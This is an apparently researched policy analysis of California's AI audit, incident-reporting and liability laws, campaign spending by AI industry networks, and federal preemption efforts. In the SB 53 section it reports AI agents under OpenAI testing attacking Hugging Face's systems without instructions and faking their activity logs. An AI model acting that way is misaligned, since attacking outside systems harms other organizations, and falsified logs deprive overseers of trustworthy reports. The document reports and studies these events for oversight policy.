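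The two laws looked modest even when Newsom signed them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and state officials had concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. By November, Newsom's advisers were recommending mandatory audits and shutdown duties, both of which were in the bill he vetoed in 2024.

### SB 813 and its protection from lawsuits

In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney's office announced that under his bill, SB 813, developers who voluntarily met safety standards set by independent panels would be eligible for "certain legal protections". Under the 26 March text, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a complete defense if a certified product injured somebody or damaged property, unless the misconduct was intentional, according to the California Senate Judiciary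 Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 29 April.

This shield was broader than the one in Illinois's SB 3444. It covered every kind of AI product and injuries of any size, and it protected even a reckless company. The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on public streets anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The table applies four versions of the bill to that example.

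| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit in court | Result for the pedestrian's family |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Complete defense for anyone sued, except for intentional misconduct | Nothing from either company |
| 1 May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence can overcome | Ordinary claim against the car company, harder claim against the developer |
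| 5 January 2026 | None | Ordinary claim against both |
| Signed on 9 September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Ordinary claim against both, with any audit as evidence |

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with a good standard. A coalition of technology and children's advocates, including TechEquity, urged McNerney to remove the shield. The coalition also doubted that anyone except the bill's sponsor, Fathom, could meet the requirements for certifiers. Fathom had estimated that only a handful of bodies could qualify and named itself as one. Committee staff added that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards.

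At the April hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with the weaker presumption. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) still described the presumption in May, but the bill no longer included it by 5 January 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits among that version's provisions. Its fiscal note still mentions the presumption, probably because staff copied the note from an earlier analysis.

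The consumer groups have a good claim to credit for this change, since they asked for it in writing and the bill moved toward their position twice. But the Judiciary Committee's staff made the same argument at length, and McNerney needed that committee's votes. Trade associations also opposed the bill, but for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms and the attorney general's lack of technical expertise, and TechNet wanted a larger role for industry. Neither is likely to have asked for the shield's removal, and after it was removed, TechNet objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

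A committee amendment in July 2026 added the signed law's sentence about audits. Staff attributed the amendment only to "stakeholder feedback". The sentence resembles what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do anyway. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's alert, says that an audit may give companies some protection but that the sentence's meaning is unclear. The sentence probably changes little. A jury could usually hear about an audit without it, and an audit that found serious faults would help the injured person.

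### The standards commission that disappeared

By June 2026 SB 813 had become a bill to create a seven-member state commission on AI standards. The commission would write minimum standards for checking whether an AI system complied with state law, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond compliance. Auditors able to apply the advanced standards could become independent verification organizations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, quotes several requests for changes. The table compares them with the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces.

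| Request | Response in July | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Encode: let the legislature appoint a meaningful share of the commission | Legislative leaders appoint two of the seven members | No commission |
| California Chamber of Commerce: seven people cannot have the expertise to set standards for every industry | Staff suggest more staff, or working groups that draft the standards | No commission; working groups advise the Government Operations Agency |
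| California Chamber of Commerce: clarify whether the standards are advice or binding rules | Staff suggest the state's ordinary rulemaking process | The agency identifies existing standards instead of writing new ones |
| TechNet: follow national and international standards | Align with existing audit frameworks where practicable | Same |
| TechNet: avoid a state definition of what "substantially exceeds compliance" | Definition stays | No such definition |

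The trade associations therefore got most of what they had asked for, while removing the commission undid Encode's success in July. The working groups must also include engineers from competing AI companies, which partly meets TechNet's 2025 request for a larger industry role. Documented requests that match the later text are good evidence of influence, but legislators may also have dropped the commission because it would have needed money and staff. The Assembly passed the final version by 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. No senator voted against it, although seven had opposed an earlier version.

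AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, started in 2025 as a simple enrollment scheme for auditors. The chamber, TechNet and two other associations opposed it in a letter, calling the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have certified expertise, face consequences for misconduct and follow clear standards. The committee's staff concluded that the lack of such a system was the main obstacle to mandatory audits. The legislature had already dropped audit clauses from SB 53 and from a law on companion chatbots.

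The signed version of AB 1405 includes much of what the associations described. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity, and anyone who was responsible at the company for what is being audited must wait 12 months before working on the audit. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. Legislators who want to require audits can now answer the objection that nobody has set rules for auditors.

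California's new AI laws still allow companies to assess themselves, though Bauer-Kahan says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state cannot expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". SB 813 states that it does not require any company to undergo an audit. An independent verification organization may also accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

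OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bills, as KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité* reports. Neither company was on the committee's list of supporters on 1 July, so their support became public between then and the signing. Chris Lehane of OpenAI explained its support in a statement just before Newsom signed, saying that AI's capabilities had entered a new chapter and that AI policy needed one too. Anthropic had given its reasons in June, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that once-abstract risks were "clearly here" and that the law should require qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models.

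### SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

The July incident was an early test of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Bauer-Kahan said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

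Three of the law's four kinds of incident clearly did not apply. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. The damage was also far below the $1 billion that would count as a catastrophe.

The fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, is a closer match. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit is exempt, but the exemption may not apply here because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty. The attorney general could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the deception. OpenAI could reply that the signed definition covers only deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, and that faked logs in a cybersecurity test did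 not.

Snow gave his opinion about two weeks before METR published its findings. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is sensible, and the expert group gave a similar warning in 2025, but an AI system attacking another company without instructions is not a routine cybersecurity incident.

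Earlier bills and drafts would probably have covered the event.

| Text | Closest description of a reportable event | Would it have covered the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as vetoed in 2024 | A model acts without a user's request, or its controls fail critically, in a way that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Probably |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Much the same | Probably |
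| SB 53, July 2025 | A model deceives its developer to subvert its controls; or a loss of control causes property damage | Probably, because of the faked logs |
| SB 53, as signed | Deception also has to show a materially increased catastrophic risk | No, according to the state, though this is open to argument |

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. In the same article, Pho reports that Wiener now thinks giving up the original bill for a narrower one was a mistake. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the July draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the incident too, and Wiener himself amended that draft a year after the veto.

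Nathan Calvin of Encode thought SB 1047 would have brought mandatory audits and made companies do more to prevent such incidents. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's bill, also called Newsom's veto of SB 1047 a mistake. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true of the definition of an incident, because the annual review SB 53 requires concerns which models and developers the law covers. Changing the list of incidents would take a new law, and nothing in SB 53 prompts one.

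Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had asked for the veto, did not regret asking. Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI, and he wanted a national institute to oversee the training method he blamed for the incident.

A duty to report would not have revealed the Hugging Face incident much sooner. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, about a week after the attack, and SB 53 allows 15 days to report. An incident in May, when AI agents took over a German website, is a stronger argument for wider reporting. The public learned of it only in September, when Reuters linked it to OpenAI.

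OpenAI also limited what outsiders could investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal right to the evidence would not have had to accept those terms, but Illinois's audit would mainly have checked whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

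### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout model development.

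OpenAI's proposal would fill a gap, since the incident happened during testing and SB 53 requires transparency reports only when a developer releases a model. But the proposal covers little beyond the kind of incident OpenAI had just had. The monitoring duty would not cover an agent that damaged a system without touching confidential data, or one that deceived only its own developer. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asks for monitoring and security but does not mention reporting the findings to the state.

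Several news reports call the request a reversal. Engadget says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, before the bill existed, and probably means SB 1047, which the company did oppose. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that the company's letter to Newsom that August did not name the bill, and calls the request a change of emphasis. That describes OpenAI's formal position more accurately, but the letter had asked California to accept commitments the company had already made. Asking for new duties a year later is a substantial change, even if OpenAI never registered its opposition.

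### Newsom's September order

On 18 September, nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward their deadlines. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for the auditor registry.

The order also directed state agencies and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The subjects included verifying companies' safety frameworks, placing evaluators inside their offices, requiring reports of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model, and creating an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch". CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not require companies to install one.

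CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that Wiener welcomed the order and said he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026". Newsom's order focused on frontier companies, although in 2024 he had criticized Wiener's framework for singling out the largest models.

### The Carnegie report on SB 53

Eight days before the recommendations appeared, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* defends the law's basic design, arguing that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious dangers if they wait. SB 53 responds by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check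 their claims.

The legislature removed the audits from the bill, so under the signed law state officials rely mostly on the companies' own documents. This helps explain why Bauer-Kahan could not tell whether anyone was complying.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California should go further than SB 53. They write that the state needs stronger outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing better AI systems. They expect the remaining choices, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports, to shape the state's approach for years.

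The new report's contributors show how small this field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert group and worked on the new report, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, now works at OpenAI, and Michael Chen, another contributor, works at the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. The report discloses all three moves. They make it harder to separate what companies ask for from what independent experts recommend, though they do not show that anyone slanted the advice.

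### The November recommendations

Newsom published his panel's recommendations on 18 November. The panel's four members were Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. The announcement printed by Random Lengths News proposes that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards. CalMatters lists the recommendations in more detail, and the table marks which ones restore text that legislators had removed or Newsom had vetoed.

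| Recommendation | Earlier California text | New or restored? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and verification during training, development and release | Yearly audits in SB 1047 (vetoed) and in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 (removed) | Restored and extended |
| Baseline standards set by the state | Standards commission in the June 2026 draft of SB 813 (removed) | Restored, now with a duty to comply |
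| Licensed auditors, who can lose their licenses | SB 813 already lets the state designate verification organizations and withdraw the designation | Extends current law |
| State officials may assign auditors to companies | None | New |
| Report critical incidents within 48 hours | 72 hours in SB 1047 (vetoed); 15 days in SB 53 | Stricter than the vetoed text |
| Report more kinds of incident | Broader definitions in SB 1047 (vetoed) and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 (removed) | Restored at least in part |
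| Protect contractors and former employees who report dangers | Contractors in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 (removed) | Contractors restored, former employees new |
| Developers show that they can shut a model down | Shutdown duty in SB 1047 (vetoed) | Restored |
| Officials may order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to act | Courts could grant orders under SB 1047 (vetoed) | New as a direct power |
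| Limit the use of AI to design AI, and disclose the computing power spent on it | None | New |

The panel also suggested a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 planned but did not fund.

Assigning auditors would address a weakness in both the Illinois act and SB 813, which let a developer pay the auditor and, in practice, choose one. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will hire them again, a credible remark because it does not flatter his own organization.

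If California had adopted the 48-hour rule without the wider definition, OpenAI would still not have had to report the Hugging Face incident. Companies will probably also dislike a deadline that differs from the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, even though one report filed within 48 hours could satisfy all three states.

The shutdown power could not stop models whose weights are already public or stolen. Limits on using AI to design AI will be hard to write because programmers at AI companies use AI tools for ordinary work. A law would have to distinguish that work from research that a model largely directs.

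Three of the recommendations closely match the three needs in the Carnegie report, but this is weak evidence that the report influenced the panel. Newsom had already asked about outside evaluation and incident reports in his September order. Recursive self-improvement was not among the order's main subjects, so the panel may have taken that concern from Carnegie's work, but many AI researchers shared it.

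### Responses before 7 December

Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Newsom's term was about to end, so much depended on the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. He promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". In that statement he endorsed two of the recommendations but did not commit to state-assigned auditors or limits on AI research.

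Anthropic was encouraging but similarly selective. Cuéllar, by then its chief global affairs officer, praised the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation and other issues. The trade associations had argued against a state standard during the debate on SB 813. TechNet had warned that companies would face conflicting requirements from California, Ohio and Connecticut, and the chamber had doubted that a small state body could cover so many industries. Both objections are stronger against mandatory standards, but the second is weaker if the standards cover only frontier models and catastrophic risks, the panel's subject.

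Wiener could not sponsor the proposals in Sacramento because voters had just elected him to Congress, where he planned to introduce AI safety legislation. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September he, Bores and Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of Illinois's law, had also asked the companies to negotiate a joint safety pact with independent verification. They still wanted legislation, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

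In the week of the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he succeeds, other developers will have a financial reason to control their agents even without new rules. But the state can sue only after it learns of an attack, so lawsuits do not replace a duty to report.

### Whether the incidents changed the companies' positions

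One view is that the companies now support regulation so that they can shape it. Darren Kimura, a technology executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought OpenAI might sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe but its request could also hold back competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had needed "substantial engineering work" and had caused costly delays to its research. If the law required every frontier developer to adopt the same safeguards, OpenAI's rivals would face the work and delays that OpenAI had already gone through.

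The auditor laws fit this view fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up almost nothing by endorsing them, because the laws do not require either company to hire an auditor. Anthropic's June proposals also resemble parts of the November recommendations. They included licensing evaluators and paying them from public or pooled funds so that they would not depend on any one developer. But Fathom's bill had proposed state-approved verifiers more than a year earlier, and a draft bill in Congress proposed licensing them, so the idea of licensing did not come only from Anthropic.

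The opposing view is that the incidents persuaded the companies that stronger rules were necessary. This explains OpenAI's August request well, which came a month after the Hugging Face disclosure and dealt with the same kind of conduct. But the companies' support for audits began earlier. Both had backed Illinois's audit mandate in May, and Amodei called for binding tests in June. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, which would burden Anthropic far more than SB 813 does. A company trying only to burden its competitors would have little reason to offer the government that much power over its own products.

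The incidents probably had more effect on the governor. In 2025 he signed a bill that did not require audits, but two months after the Hugging Face attack he ordered the study of stronger rules. He later presented its recommendations in Washington as a model for other states. He was widely expected to run for president, and public alarm about AI gave him a political reason to act. The companies' support made the change easier for him, but no developer is known to have asked for state-assigned auditors or for officials who can order a shutdown.

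## Campaign spending and federal pressure on state bills

Companies can influence a state bill without requesting amendments, by spending on elections to reward or punish legislators or by supporting federal action that would override the states. These efforts take place outside a bill's hearings, so they don't produce the position letters and committee analyses that make some amendments traceable.

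Campaign spending and federal pressure overlap. When Leading the Future (2025), the AI industry's largest campaign network, announced its first advertisements, it promised to support candidates who wanted a "consistent national regulatory framework". Its nonprofit arm has urged Congress to adopt a White House proposal that would preempt state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker*.

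### Who funds the campaign networks

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, works through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must stay independent of the candidates they help. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces $25 million of its support to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. Some of this money had been pledged but not yet received by June, when WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the network had raised a little over $75 million.

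OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Brockman, its president, donates in a "personal capacity", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. This distinction lets the company support Illinois's law as a step toward a national standard while Brockman funds a network that opposes state-by-state regulation.

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the main network on the other side, Public First. It has three super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, which Anthropic (2026) says "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The company disclosed this restriction only after a reporter asked whether its first gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors,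 according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

Anthropic's money can still help Public First's election work indirectly. Tax rules bar the nonprofit from making election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean half or more of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly as much of other donors' money on candidates. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit sent almost $10 million to one of its super PACs in the second quarter of 2026. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC. Anthropic's employees can also contribute to a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes.

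Meta's spending is the most relevant to state bills because the candidates it supports could vote on them. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Meta had started one super PAC partly to counter state regulation of AI. Meta and Google also created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for candidates to the California legislature.

The figures in the table come from different dates, and the networks supplied some of them. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) report what the two main networks said they had raised. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their spending on the midterms, and Jenkins' *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) covers Meta.

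| Network | Known donors | Raised | Spent | Main races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans | More than $140 million, by its own count in April 2026 | At least $54 million | Congress |
| Public First | Anthropic (not for elections), Amodei, AI company employees | More than $80 million, by its own count in June 2026 | More than $63 million, by its own count | Congress |
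| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million available | Unclear; Meta and Google supplied most of the $20 million or more of AI money in state races by August | State offices |

Meta's spending is very uncertain. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, counted only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's committees in June. The two counts may treat transfers between committees differently, or Meta may have spent heavily over the summer.

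Leading the Future is also active in state races. Jenkins reports that it endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states, including Utah, and spent $800,000 supporting the Republican who won the primary for governor of Kansas. Some of its spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

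Most of the advertisements do not discuss AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns and found one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network supported both men. A win for one of its candidates is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

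### Alex Bores's race for Congress

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, as its first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. He lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by 35 percent to 39 with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

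*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on the year's primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. It ran ads attacking his past work for Palantir, a data company whose clients include immigration authorities, and the donations he received from Palantir employees. Groups that favor AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to help him, including over $13 million from a Public First super PAC.

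It is hard to say whether Leading the Future caused Bores's defeat. Lasher had the support of the retiring incumbent and Hochul, for whom he had been policy director, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to help him. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote, partly because the attacks had made him nationally known. The safety groups' spending may not have had much effect either. They spent a lot of their money near the end, but the final gap was no smaller than in any May poll.

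The attack was also supposed to influence other politicians. Transformer thinks Leading the Future was trying to make an example of Bores, as Fairshake had done with Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent more than $40 million to defeat Brown in 2024. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports Bores's warning that the spending would deter other state lawmakers from regulating AI. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues more generally that such money affects how politicians vote once in office. It points to the cryptocurrency, oil and drug industries, but these comparisons cannot show that AI money has already changed a vote on a state bill.

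The result cannot show whether Bores was right, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill usually leaves no record of that decision. The votes on two state bills do not suggest a strong deterrent. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in May, when the ads against Bores were already running, and the California Assembly passed SB 813 easily two months after he lost. These votes are imperfect tests, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills by the time they became law. A better test would be a vote on a bill that every large developer opposed, in a state where Meta was spending heavily.

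Legislators could also draw opposite lessons from the money. Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so sponsoring an AI safety bill brought him more help than harm. But the safety groups concentrated their money on a single famous race, and a little-known state legislator could not count on the same support.

After the primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Public First's winners included Wiener.

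Campaign money also did not reliably win politicians' agreement. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company. Still, an industry can block legislation without having most politicians on its side. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesperson, pointed out after the election that any AI bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate.

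### The December order and preemption in Congress

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws also risked losing some federal broadband money. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

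The order also called for a bill that Congress could pass to replace state rules. Mondaq's *White House AI Policy Update*, a law firm's account, notes that Section 8(b) exempted some state laws from this proposal, including child safety protections. Republican leaders in Congress had already failed twice to preempt state AI laws, according to an opinion article in the Deseret News (2026). The Senate voted down the first attempt in July 2025.

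Congress considered several more proposals in 2026. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year freeze on state AI laws. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, warning that the industry would use the clause to challenge state measures in court. In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes both the letter and the FRONTIER Act.

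The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. One clause would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. These are the central duties of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the clause could cancel Illinois's audits before they begin in 2028. State rules that protect minors would remain in force. Under a summary Trahan published in November, stricter state laws would also stand, which suggests preemption was still an open question.

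Senate Republican leader John Thune has drafted a bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. In September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that Congress did not expect to vote on AI regulation soon. None of the proposals had become law by late November.

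### Utah's HB 286

The Trump administration had more success in Utah with a one-sentence message. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 on 19 January 2026, according to PPC Land. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a revised text dated 28 January, would have required developers to publish and carry out public safety and child protection plans, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

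Much of the bill resembled California's SB 53, including the computing and revenue thresholds and the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. PYMNTS reports that it also capped penalties at $1 million. The child protection plan was new and applied to chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. Fiefia cited the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family blames ChatGPT for encouraging his suicide. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

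A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. Then, on 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo to Utah Senate majority leader Kirk Cullimore Jr. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the legislation "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the memo three days later, which may be why Mondaq dates it to 15 February.

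The memo gave no reasons. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. The child safety exception in Trump's order did not protect HB 286, perhaps because the bill also regulated catastrophic risks. Utah News Dispatch reports that a separate bill on companion chatbots kept advancing after the memo arrived, which makes it more likely that the White House objected to HB 286's duties on frontier developers than to its child protections.

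Some conservatives supported the bill. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended it as a measured bill that created no new agency and did not dictate how companies design their products. The advocacy group Parents RISE! complained in a letter to state officials that "unelected officials in D.C." were trying to kill the "bare minimum". Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, said regulation "should be left to the states". No frontier developer is known to have taken a public position on HB 286 or to have asked the White House to oppose it. Once the memo arrived, companies that disliked the bill had little reason to speak up.

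The Utah House never held a final vote on the bill. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside on the floor. Utah News Dispatch also reports that it stalled in the House, but Broadband Breakfast says it died in the Senate.

There is good evidence that the memo stopped the bill. The bill had unanimous committee support but stalled within weeks of the White House's written demand, and House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns. Other objections, made in private, may also have contributed. Trade associations in California mostly listed the changes they wanted, but the White House called this bill unfixable, so Fiefia could not satisfy it with amendments.

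The same tactic would probably not have worked on Democratic leaders. Hochul signed New York's replacement text in March and Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law in July, both after the order. Opposing the president is riskier for Republican legislators, but Fiefia, who did so, still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 on the day Bores lost. In September Cox asked Congress for a national framework. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that Cox also wanted whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which HB 286 would have provided at the state level.

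Colorado repealed a 2024 AI act that dealt with algorithmic discrimination rather than frontier AI. The act regulated companies that built or used systems such as software that rejects job or loan applicants because of their race or sex. The legislature first postponed the act. A lawsuit then challenged it, and a task force negotiated a replacement before legislators repealed the original. Opponents in Colorado therefore had to bargain over a new text, which the White House did not have to do in Utah.

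### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written and had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas that the FRONTIER Act would take over. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes the company's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate".

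Critics did not think this federal law was strong. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Wiener said it did not do enough to protect the public. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, published a response on 18 October, two days after the leak. The table compares his promises with the objections, using Stanciuc's article and a Russian-language report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

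| Subject | Leaked draft | Objection | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States would lose important powers | Rewrite the clause, which was "not precise enough" |
| Blocking a model | Only the Commerce Department may seek a suspension, and only from a federal court | A dangerous model would become harder to stop | Clarify the approach |
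| Size of the risk | Foreseeable, imminent, and more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | Too high | Reassess the thresholds |
| Evaluators | Must register, but need no license; developers may pay them | They would compete to be cheap and undemanding | Propose requirements, with measures against shopping for a lenient evaluator |

Cimino was most specific about state laws, writing that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. The blogger thezvi reproduced the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. California's governor had ordered a study of both subjects a month before the statement. Cimino did not abandon preemption, because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that let states add their own rules.

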